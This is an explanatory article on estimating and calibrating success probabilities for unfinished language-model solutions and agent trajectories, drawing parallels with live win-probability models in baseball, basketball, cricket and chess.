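# Calibrating value estimates for incomplete model outputs and agent trajectories

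## What does it mean to put a number on something unfinished?

A value estimate is a forecast of how an unfinished sequence will end. A familiar example is the live win probability that broadcasters show during a game. Developers of language models similarly estimate the chance that a half-written answer will succeed, or that an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) will complete a task it has started. Both kinds of estimate can be tested by checking whether cases given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time.

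A baseball game is tied in the bottom of the ninth, the last regular half-inning. The home team is batting with runners on first and third and nobody out, and a single run wins. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) uses George Lindsey's counts from the 1959 and 1960 seasons, in which teams failed to score from that position 13% of the time. So the home team wins in the ninth with probability 0.87. Otherwise the game goes to extra innings, and if each team is equally likely to win there, the home team's overall win probability is 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.935.

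Suppose a language model is asked how much a farmer earns a day if she collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. So far it has written only "she uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs". The model then finishes the solution 100 times from that point, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 96 of the completions reach the correct answer, $18, the half-written solution has a success probability of about 0.96. Each sampled completion is called a rollout.

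Both numbers have the same form:

V(prefix) = E[outcome | prefix, continuation policy]

The prefix is the part that exists so far, and the continuation policy is whatever finishes it, such as the players, the language model or the agent. E is the average outcome over all the ways the rest could go, weighted by their probabilities. When the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, E is the probability of success.

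The choice of outcome can reverse a decision. From first and third with nobody out, Lindsey's teams scored 1.94 runs on average in the rest of the inning. If the defence deliberately walks the next batter and so loads the bases, the average rises to 2.22, but the chance of no run at all also rises, from 13% to 18%. In a tied ninth inning only the first run counts, so Baumer and colleagues recommend the walk. (Lindsey had only 119 innings of the one kind and 92 of the other, and the five-point gap is about one standard error, so the advice is shakier than it looks.)

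The continuation policy is easier to overlook because in sport it usually goes unstated. Lindsey's counts, for example, describe the average major-league team of his day. The policy matters a great deal with language models, since a strong model may succeed from a prefix where a weak one would fail. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines success probability for a stated language model, and notes that the models that score prefixes usually get no information about which model will complete them. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the same expectation for agents, conditioned on the current state and the action just taken.

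### Three targets that look alike

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step or prefix of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Researchers have trained PRMs on at least three different targets: the expected outcome, the best outcome still reachable, and the correctness of the steps so far.

The first two can be estimated from the same rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps automatically by running eight completions from each and checking the final answers. Its soft estimate is the share of completions that succeed, which approximates the expected outcome. Its hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise, which estimates whether the model can still reach the correct answer. If a prefix has success probability p, eight rollouts produce a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 57% for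 p = 0.1 and 94% for p = 0.3, so a PRM that learned hard labels perfectly would still badly overestimate the probability of success.

Correctness of the steps is a different matter altogether. Suppose the model had written "she uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs". The counts in this table are invented, but they show how the targets come apart:

| Prefix | Successes in 8 rollouts | Soft estimate | Hard estimate | Steps so far correct? |
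|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 + 4 = 7 eggs" | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | yes |
| "3 + 4 = 6 eggs" | 5 | 0.63 | 1 | no |
| Sound opening of a problem too hard for the model | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | yes |

In the last row, a correct ending exists, and a better solver would find it. The hard estimate measures whether this policy reaches a correct ending in eight tries, which only approximates whether one is reachable.

The middle row is realistic. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the working of models that reason at length before they answer. In one example, the model's reasoning carries the error 3 + 4 = 6 through to a total of $20, but the model then gives the right answer, $18. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving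 the planted error uncorrected in their reasoning. A judge of steps should mark such a prefix wrong, but a forecaster should give it better than even odds of leading to the correct answer.

Those rates should not be applied to errors that a model makes by itself. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, their GSM8K figures show a right answer in only about 5% to 11% of the cases where the reasoning had gone wrong. A likely reason is that the model can detect a planted error because it would not have made it, whereas its own errors tend to reflect a gap in its abilities. Two prefixes with equally serious errors can therefore have very different values.

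Researchers disagree about what a process reward model (PRM) should estimate. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, hold that correctness belongs to the step itself and cannot depend on who finishes the solution. They therefore consider rollout labels noisy, since a wrong step becomes a false positive if the model later corrects it, and a right step becomes a false negative if the model later goes wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, likewise distinguish PRMs, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. By contrast, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the process reward as the success probability of the prefix, because a scorer has only the prefix available during generation. A footnote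 in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that both definitions are in use.

The targets would stay closer together if errors could never be undone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes that setting, where a mistake carries over to every later step and a solution is right exactly when all its steps are. But most current reasoning models backtrack, so a successful trajectory (the whole sequence from start to outcome) can contain wrong steps.

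The choice of target affects results. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 samples once by rollouts and once by asking a larger model to judge each step, then trained a PRM on each set. The PRM trained on judged labels was better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 46.5 to 40.1 on a measure that balances catching errors against accepting correct work. The PRM trained on rollout labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, 65.9% to 65.3%. The second gap is too small to rely on, but the first suggests that much of what Xie and colleagues call noise is correct labelling of a different target. Of the three targets, only the expected outcome is a frequency that can be checked against final results, so it is the only one to which calibration applies directly.

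### Calibration, worked on ten forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, a share p succeed. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so no single forecast of 0.7 is right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model which always gives 0.7 and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

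The table below lists ten invented forecasts for ten prefixes, with the outcome of each. The last two columns show how much each forecast adds to the two standard measures of forecast error.

| Prefix | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
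| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.511 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.223 |

To check calibration, sort the forecasts into bins of similar values and compare each bin's average forecast with its success rate. The bins here are 0.9 (success rate 0.75), 0.6 (0.67) and 0.2 (0). A reliability diagram plots the success rate against the forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, points below it mean overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

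ECE = 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.3 × |0.67 − 0.6| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.2| = 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.14

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Putting the 0.6 and 0.9 forecasts into one bin lowers it to 0.10, although no forecast has changed. It also depends on chance. Four prefixes that each have a true success probability of 0.9 will include at least one failure 34% of the time, so the 0.9 bin is not evidence of overconfidence. With ten cases, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually show a sizeable ECE.

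The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, here 1.64 / 10 = 0.164. Log loss is the mean of −ln(the probability given to what happened), here 5.226 / 10 = 0.523. Lower is better for both. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the two to papers of 1950 and 1952 and classes both as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected score only by stating the true probability. For the Brier score one line of algebra shows it. If the true probability is p and the forecast is x, the expected score is

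p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term is luck that no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only at x = p.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If prefix 4 had received 0.99 instead of 0.9, its squared error would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98 and its log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of exactly 1 would have made its log loss infinite, and therefore the average too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) reports an infinite mean log score for the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts. It also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat assigning zero probability to a very improbable event as "an unforgivable sin". Log loss may still be the right score for a system that acts on its own forecasts.

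### A calibrated forecast can be useless, and a useful one uncalibrated

Half of the ten prefixes succeeded. A forecaster who ignores them and gives 0.5 every time has an ECE of zero, because all the forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast and the success rate are both 0.5. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves this for any constant forecast equal to overall accuracy. On new data the success rate will differ slightly, so the error will be small instead of zero. Such a forecast cannot help anyone choose between two prefixes, because it gives both the same value.

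Matta and colleagues add that calibration is always a property of a forecaster on a particular set of cases. A constant estimate of 0.5 would be far too low on easy problems and far too high on hard ones, but the two errors cancel in the total. Unfinished work can also be divided by the stage it has reached, and an average over all stages can hide errors at each one.

Moving each of the original forecasts halfway to 1 distorts them, turning 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, but keeps their order. A common measure of order is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Across the table's 25 pairs of one success and one failure, the AUROC is 20.5 / 25 = 0.82 both before and after the change.

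Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, here a Brier score of 0.25. Miscalibration is how much the mean score would fall if the forecaster replaced each forecast with the success rate observed at that forecast, smoothed where needed so that the rates never fall as the forecasts rise. Discrimination is how much lower these corrected forecasts would score than the constant forecast.

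| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.164 | 0.523 | 0.82 | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Moved halfway to 1 | 0.30 | 0.271 | 0.795 | 0.82 | 0.129 | 0.108 |

The distorted forecasts have a worse Brier score than the constant forecast, which contains no information about individual prefixes. But the distorted forecasts retain all the information in the original ones, and someone with enough past outcomes could undo the distortion.

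Whether the distortion does harm depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N complete solutions, a scorer rates them, and the system keeps the top one. Beam search scores partial solutions instead. It holds K of them, has the model write M possible next steps for each, scores all K × M candidates and keeps the best K. As Park and colleagues observe, only the order of the scores matters in either procedure. Their actual values matter when a system must decide whether to give up on a problem, ask for help or make more attempts. PRMs tend to err towards optimism, as in the third row.

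Distorted scores keep prefixes in the right order only if the same distortion applies to every prefix. A scorer that is too generous to long solutions but fair to short ones also gets the order wrong. Combining step scores can introduce errors too. Wang and colleagues rated a finished solution by its lowest step score, and others multiply the scores together. Multiplication makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct given that the earlier ones are. But if the scores are forecasts of the final outcome, multiplying 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives a solution 0.315, even though its latest forecast is 0.9. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on rollouts, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum.

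Ordinary reward models do little more than rank answers. Developers train them on comparisons of finished answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. Adding 5 to every score therefore changes no predictions, and a reward of 2.3 cannot be read as a probability until someone calibrates the scale against outcomes.

### Coherence over time

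A forecaster who follows one trajectory from start to finish makes a whole series of forecasts of the same event, and the series has to satisfy a condition of its own. Write Y for the outcome and Vₜ for its expected value given everything known at step t. The law of iterated expectations holds that averaging a better-informed expectation over what one might learn gives back the less-informed one:

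E[Vₜ₊₁ | known at t] = E[ E[Y | known at t+1] | known at t ] = E[Y | known at t] = Vₜ

So the present forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. The forecast may change as much as new information warrants, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change.

Suppose a model is about to write the next step of a solution. With probability 0.6 the step is sound, and from there the model succeeds 80% of the time. With probability 0.4 it contains a slip, and from there the model succeeds 30% of the time. The forecast before the step has to be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The tree has four paths:

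| Path | Probability | Successive forecasts | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step, success | 0.48 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.08 |
| Sound step, failure | 0.12 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.68 |
| Slip, success | 0.12 | 0.6, 0.3, 1 | 0.58 |
| Slip, failure | 0.28 | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.18 |

The first change is +0.2 with probability 0.6 and −0.3 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero, and the changes from 0.8 and from 0.3 to the final result also average to zero. The last column, weighted by the path probabilities, averages 0.24, which is 0.6 × 0.4. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021), which applies the idea to professional basketball, shows that any coherent forecast starting at p has an expected total squared movement of p(1 − p), however many steps it takes. More movement than that means the forecaster is overreacting to news, and in Foster and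 Stine's experience too much movement is more common than too little.

The martingale property concerns all trajectories that share a prefix, and it is easy to misapply by looking only at the successful ones. Among those, the average forecast after the step is (0.48 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.70, up from 0.60. This rise is expected, because forecasts for trajectories that eventually succeed do increase on average.

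Calibration at every stage does not guarantee coherence. A scorer might correctly give 0.8 or 0.3 after the step, then give every solution 0.6 one line later. Both sets of forecasts pass a calibration check, since 60% of all the solutions succeed, but anyone who saw the 0.8 could predict the fall to 0.6. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, state that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated as a sequence if and only if it forms a martingale with the outcome added as the last term. This scorer fails because its later forecast leaves out information used in the earlier one. The outcome has to be included because a scorer that always gives 0.9 also produces forecasts with no predictable change, and its error shows only when they are compared with the results.

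A change of continuation policy can make accurate forecasts look incoherent. Suppose the model in the tree writes two candidates for the next step and a perfect scorer keeps the better one. At least one candidate is sound with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the average forecast after the step is 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.72. This is predictably higher than the starting forecast of 0.60, even though every forecast is accurate for a model that continues without selection. If the scorer will select the next step, the starting forecast should be 0.72.

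## How are live win probabilities built in baseball, basketball and chess?

Baseball analysts either count how past games ended from similar situations or combine the probabilities of individual plays. Basketball analysts usually fit a formula that uses the lead and the time left, and chess programs convert an engine's assessment of a position into an expected result. These methods all estimate an expected result, but they make different assumptions about how the rest of the game will go.

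### Baseball: counting games and chaining plays

A baseball game pauses after every play, and a few numbers describe where it stands. Each of the three bases is either empty or occupied, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements of runners. A team bats until it has made three outs, so there can be 0, 1 or 2 outs during play, which gives 8 × 3 = 24 combinations of bases and outs. The inning, the batting side and the score complete the description, except for who is playing.

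Lindsey, a Canadian defence consultant, published two studies of such situations, in 1961 and 1963. For the later one his father recorded the scoring in more than 6,000 half-innings, according to Albert, in *Beyond Runs Expectancy*. Lindsey tabulated how many runs teams went on to score from each of the 24 combinations, and separately how often a team won from a given score in a given inning. Together the two tables give a win probability for the batting team at any point:

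P(win) = Σ P(R more runs this half-inning | bases, outs) × P(win | score after R runs, next half-inning)

The sum runs over R = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treats the rest of the half-inning as a single step. Lindsey reported in *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (1963) that the most valuable runs are the one that ties the game and the one that puts the batting team ahead.

In *Player Win Averages*, Mills and Mills (1970) broke the half-inning into single plays. They recorded about 155,000 plays from the 1969 season and counted how often each combination of occupied bases and outs led to each of the others. A computer then used these frequencies to simulate thousands of games from each of nearly 8,000 situations.

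Bobby Thomson faced one of the situations in the 1951 playoff that decided the National League championship. His team was two runs behind in the bottom of the ninth, with one out and runners on second and third, and he hit a home run to win. The home team won 264 of 1,000 computer-simulated games from that point, so Mills and Mills put its chance at 26.4%. Each simulated game is a rollout, and 1,000 of them give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

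One season has too few plays to estimate win probabilities by counting the results of real games. Its 155,000 plays average about 19 for each of the 8,000 situations, but about 6,500 for each of the 24 combinations of outs and occupied bases. Chaining can pool plays into those combinations because it assumes that a given play is as likely in the second inning as in the ninth, whatever the score.

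Simulation isn't necessary either. In *Win Expectancy*, the analyst Tom Tango, writing as Tangotiger, calculated a full table recursively from the scoring of the 2010–2015 seasons. The usual technique is backward induction, which starts at the end of the game, where the values are known, and works towards the beginning.

Suppose the score is tied in the bottom of the ninth, with the bases loaded and two outs. The next play either brings in the winning run or ends the inning, and extra innings are roughly an even bet. With an out rate of 68%, which is what Tango's table implies, the home team's win probability is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. Now take a situation that may be a few plays earlier, with two outs and a runner on second only. Marchi, in *Simulation*, gives the frequency of each next situation in 2016. The values in the third column for runners still on base come from Tango's table:

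| Next situation | Probability | Home win probability from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runner scores and the game ends | 0.161 | 1 | 0.161 |
| Runners on first and second, two outs | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.095 |
| Runners on first and third, two outs | 0.033 | 0.635 | 0.021 |
| Third out, extra innings | 0.650 | 0.5 | 0.325 |

The products add up to 0.602, and Tango's value is 0.608. The two sources cover different seasons, and Marchi's frequencies leave out steals and wild pitches, which on the whole help the batting team. The same step for the first batter in the bottom of a tied ninth gives 0.636, compared with Tango's 0.634. Earlier innings use the same procedure, except that the third out takes the value for the start of the next half-inning.

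Each value in a chained table is the weighted average of the values that can follow it, so the table is coherent over time by construction if plays follow the assumed frequencies.

Counting has the advantage of needing no such assumption, since the analyst only looks up similar games and sees who won. Its weakness is obvious from a game between the Boston Red Sox and the Tampa Bay Rays. Boston led by two runs in the bottom of the tenth, and under current rules the Rays began the inning with a runner on second. Christopher Keyes followed the inning by counting results from 2000 to 2019. The last column below gives the matching entries in Tango's table, for the ninth inning:

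| Outs and runner | Past games | Boston's chance, counted | Boston's chance, chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 outs, second base | 11 | 82% | 81% |
| 1 out, second base | 30 | 83% | 89% |
| 2 outs, second base | 54 | 94% | 95% |
| 2 outs, third base | 12 | 100% | 96% |

The counted figures barely move after the first out, even though an out helps a team that is protecting a lead. In the last row, all 12 earlier teams had won, so the count gave Boston a 100% chance. The Rays then won on an error and a home run, which makes the log loss of that forecast infinite. TangoTiger (2003) posted a counted table in *Empirical Win Probabilities* and warned readers to be careful because of the sample size.

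Older seasons provide more games, but those games may not be comparable to recent ones. Teams scored 4.12 runs a game in 1992, 5.14 in 2000 and 4.07 in 2014, according to Baseball Prospectus, and a one-run lead is safer when runs are scarce. Chained tables are easier to adapt because the analyst can change the scoring rate and rerun the recursion. FanGraphs' *Get to Know* describes interpolating between a set of Tango's tables, which cover scoring levels from 3.0 to 6.5 runs a game in steps of half a run.

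Both methods normally describe average teams. Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* states this as a ground rule, and Baseball Savant's *game strategy explorer*, which uses the 2016–2025 seasons, ignores who is playing. Lindsey had already called the all-average game "mythical" and left the adjustments to shrewd managers. A chain can improve on this by giving each batter his own transition probabilities, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Baseball* does to find good batting orders. It is harder to relax the assumption that only the current situation matters, which, as Marchi notes, leaves no room for momentum within an inning.

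### Basketball: the lead and the clock

A basketball lead changes by small amounts many times in a game, and the sum of many small changes tends towards a normal distribution. In 1994 the statistician Hal Stern used this to write down a win probability that needs no table. He treated the home team's lead as a Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed. Let t be the fraction of the game already played and l the home team's current lead. Over the rest of the game the lead will change by an average of (1 − t)μ points, with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − t). The home team wins if its final lead is above zero, so

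P(home win) = Φ( [l + (1 − t)μ] / [σ√(1 − t)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant μ is the home advantage over a whole game, and σ measures how much the final margin varies. Stern estimated them from the scores at the end of each quarter in 493 professional games of the 1991–92 season, and obtained μ = 4.87 points and σ = 15.82 points.

Suppose the home team leads by 5 with 6 of the 48 minutes left. Then 1 − t = 0.125, the expected final lead is 5 + 0.125 × 4.87 = 5.61, and the standard deviation of what remains is 15.82 × √0.125 = 5.59. The ratio is 1.00, and Φ(1.00) = 0.84. The same lead is worth different amounts at other times:

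| Time left | Home team leads by 5 | Score tied |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 6 minutes | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 1 minute | 0.99 | 0.52 |

A forecast that leaves out the time remaining cannot reproduce this pattern. Foster and Stine fitted a deliberately crude model that used only the score difference. It gave the home team a 0.568 chance of winning a tied game whether three quarters or three seconds remained, and it treated a five-point lead in the first quarter the same as one with 10 seconds left.

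A later paper, *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (2015), provides a check on σ. It also models professional basketball as a random walk, and it calls a lead 90% safe when the other team has a 90% chance of never drawing level. That happens when the lead equals 0.4602 times the square root of the seconds remaining, or about 11 points with 10 minutes left. In a random walk with no drift, a team that draws level is as likely to lose as to win from there, so a 90% chance of never being caught is a 95% chance of winning. The rule therefore implies σ ≈ 15.0 points for a full game, close to Stern's figure from a different set of seasons.

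Stern's formula is also a regression in disguise. The quantity inside Φ can be rearranged as

(1/σ) × l/√(1 − t) + (μ/σ) × √(1 − t)

which is a weighted sum of two known quantities. Fitting the weights to past results is called probit regression. Logistic regression is a close relative that replaces Φ(z) with 1/(1 + e^−z) and lets the analyst add other inputs. Baumer and colleagues describe a model by McFarlane (2019) that uses the time left, the score difference and the point spread, which is the bookmakers' forecast of the margin before the game. McFarlane used it to judge whether teams made good decisions near the end.

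The effect of a lead depends on the time left, so the inputs cannot simply be added together. In Stern's formula, the weight on each point of lead is proportional to 1/√(1 − t), so a point counts 2.4 times as much with 6 minutes left as with 36. Foster and Stine's better model estimates this weight from the data, by multiplying the score difference by a smooth function of game time.

Pre-game strength, by contrast, matters less as the game goes on. It can replace μ in Stern's formula. A home team expected to win by 10 would then have a 67% chance of winning if tied at half-time, compared with 59% for an average home team. If tied with a minute left, their chances would be 54% and 52%. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) uses this version for simulated games, with a separate drift for each pair of teams.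 *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for college basketball* (2022) also builds on Stern, fitting a model to over 30,000 college games and using it to predict more than 10,000 others.

Like the baseball chain, these models use only the current score and situation. A regression learns directly from who won, whereas the chain learns only what happens on the next play and calculates the chance of winning from that.

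### A test of the chained method in cricket

*The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) compared the two approaches on Twenty20 cricket. Each side bats once, for at most 120 legal balls, and has ten wickets (a wicket is a batter getting out). The side batting second must pass a known target before it runs out of balls or wickets. Three numbers therefore describe the chase: balls remaining, wickets in hand and runs required.

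Mishra took 1,162 chases from the Indian Premier League between 2008 and 2026, with 130,029 legal balls. The chained model estimates the probability of each of eight results of the next ball, from 0 to 6 runs or a wicket, and a single backward pass then gives the win probability in every state. The values satisfy the recursion to within a billionth. Mishra trained it and several directly fitted models on the earlier seasons and tested them all on the last three, which contained 164 matches:

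| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (average success rate) | 0.250 | 0.694 | 0.017 |
| Chained model | 0.164 | 0.531 | 0.163 |
| Chained model, recent seasons weighted more | 0.149 | 0.474 | 0.131 |
| Logistic regression on required runs per over | 0.140 | 0.438 | 0.077 |
| Boosted decision trees on the same three numbers | 0.141 | 0.437 | 0.077 |

The constant forecast again has the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. Among the useful forecasts, the boosted trees beat the chained model by 0.094 nats of log loss (nats are the units when using natural logarithms), although both had the same three inputs. This means the trees gave the actual outcome about 10% more probability, on a geometric average. A logistic regression with only one input also beat the chained model.

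The size of that gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.174. The gap also shrinks by more than half, to 0.037, when the chained model gives more weight to recent seasons. Scoring had risen from 1.34 runs a ball in the training seasons to 1.60 in the test seasons, and a chained model that underestimates every ball accumulates that error over the rest of the innings. The original gap therefore reflects both an outdated scoring rate and whatever else is wrong with the chained model.

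Mishra isolated the second problem by looking only at the training seasons. The chain's win probabilities were too extreme in both directions. When the batting side needed 10 to 12 runs an over, the chain gave it an average win probability of 18%, but it won 29% of the time. When the side needed fewer than 6, the chain gave it 97.7%, and it won 96.3% of the time. Yet the predicted frequencies of single-ball results were almost perfect at every required rate. Mishra concludes that the error comes from treating each ball as independent of the previous ones once the state is known.

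Runs do cluster in the data. After a ball that brings more runs than usual for the situation, the next few tend to as well, and the effect fades after three to five balls. But wickets are slightly less likely than expected just after another wicket. Clustering of runs makes the total from the remaining balls more variable than it would be if each ball were independent. More hard chases then succeed and more easy ones fail, which fits the errors in the chain.

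It is less clear how much of the error is due to clustering. Mishra simulated chases by copying sequences of up to 20 consecutive real balls instead of drawing each ball separately. This preserved the clustering and reduced the average calibration gap by 26%, from 0.061 to 0.045. Mishra regards this reduction as a minimum, since each join between copied sequences breaks the dependence between balls.

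Conditions that last a whole innings, such as the pitch or the quality of the bowling, may account for some of the rest. Mishra shuffled the balls within each innings, which keeps the innings' scoring level but randomizes the order. The correlation between neighbouring balls fell from 0.044 to 0.008, so Mishra attributes only 18% of it to shared conditions. But shared conditions affect every ball in the innings, so their effect on the total grows over a long chase. By a rough calculation, a constant correlation of 0.008 raises the variance of the runs from 60 balls by nearly half, while the short-lived clustering raises it by about a fifth.

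The model also gives batters slightly too much credit. Analysts often measure a batter's contribution by adding up the changes in win probability on the balls he faces, and the bowler receives the opposite amount. If the model is right, these changes should average zero over many innings, but with the adjusted chain they summed to +62.3 wins for the batters. That is about 0.0005 wins per ball, too little to notice on any one ball but enough to distort career totals. Mishra removes this bias by subtracting the average change at each level of win probability, which cuts Virat Kohli's total from 3.83 wins to 2.25.

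Mishra attributes the surplus to the same miscalibration, but clustering alone could not produce it. The recursion sets each state's value to the average of the possible next values, weighted by the frequency of each outcome of the next ball. If those frequencies are right in every state, the average change is zero even if the balls are not independent. So the frequencies must be slightly wrong somewhere, perhaps within the broad bands of required rate that Mishra checked. Wides and no-balls, which reduce the runs required without using up a ball, are another possible source.

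The trade-off Mishra describes does not depend on this detail. A chained model accounts exactly for how much each ball changed the odds, but its probabilities are miscalibrated because it ignores clustering. A model fitted directly to results can be calibrated in each state, but its successive forecasts are not coherent. After a ball hit for four, for example, the batting side's true chance is a little higher than the new state suggests, so the forecast tends to drift upwards over the next few balls. Correcting the chained model's output afterwards improves calibration, but the corrected probabilities no longer satisfy the recursion. Mishra therefore recommends keeping two models, the fitted one to report probabilities and the chained one to credit players.

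Mishra presents this as an empirical finding about one league and one description of the state. The natural remedy is to add more information to the state. Adding the number of balls the batter had faced, a common sign that he is settled, made no difference to the boosted trees. But Mishra does not report trying the runs scored off the last few balls, which are known before the next delivery and seem the obvious candidate. Adding them would make the chain larger, but it could still be solved backwards.

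### Chess: from an engine's score to an expected result

Chess has far too many positions for a table of whole games. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) ran 100,000 games between two copies of the chess program Stockfish and found that the positions after White's tenth move were almost all different. Neither counting nor backward induction is feasible at that point. Forecasters instead use an engine, a program like Stockfish that searches possible continuations and scores the position. Scores are traditionally given in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn's value, and a positive score favours White.

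A centipawn score is not a probability, so someone has to fit a curve that converts it to results. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The free chess site Lichess uses a logistic curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

If White is one pawn ahead, the exponent is −0.368 and the expected score is 0.59. The expected score rises to 0.75 if White is three pawns ahead. Lichess calibrated this curve on players rated around 2300, who are strong amateurs or masters.

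Stockfish has a model of its own, which its developers fitted to games that the engine played against itself. It estimates wins, draws and losses separately. For a score of x pawns,

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − x)/b)) and P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^((a + x)/b))

and the remaining probability goes to a draw. The parameters a and b depend on how many pieces are left. The developers scale the score so that a = 1 at a reference amount of material, and b is then about 0.2. At one pawn ahead, White wins with probability 0.5, and the chance of a loss is negligible. The other half of the games are draws, so the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For two pawns the model gives over 0.99.

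A one-pawn advantage is worth 0.59 on one curve and 0.75 on the other, and a two-pawn advantage is worth 0.68 and 0.99. Most of the difference comes from whether the curve assumes that humans or engines will finish the game. A top engine almost always wins when it is two pawns ahead, while humans regularly fail to.

Keren's experiments show how strongly the result from the same starting position depends on the continuation policy. Keren measured how much a chess player gains by cheating with a few moves suggested by a strong engine. The players were two copies of Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, about the level of someone past the beginner stage. White scored 0.515 on average without help, 0.705 with one move from full-strength Stockfish at a well-chosen moment, and 0.822 with two. A single such move at a random moment had no measurable effect.

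Keren also compared the 1500-rated engine with human players rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess. The forecasts came from Stockfish's expected score, which Keren had recalibrated at each move number on games between the weakened engines. The table gives White's average final score after White reached a given forecast:

| Forecast for White | Engine, move 15 | Humans, move 15 | Engine, move 30 | Humans, move 30 |
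|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Humans did worse than the engine at every level of advantage, by 0.08 on average, and the gap was widest for large advantages late in the game. Keren points to calculation errors and time pressure. The comparison is somewhat rough, because a 1500 rating on Lichess may not match the strength of Stockfish's 1500 setting. The forecasts also didn't fit the engine's own games perfectly. When the forecast was 0.75, the average result was 0.67 at move 15 and 0.81 at move 30. Still, the engine's curve would overestimate how well these players do with an advantage, especially in the positions that look most clearly won.

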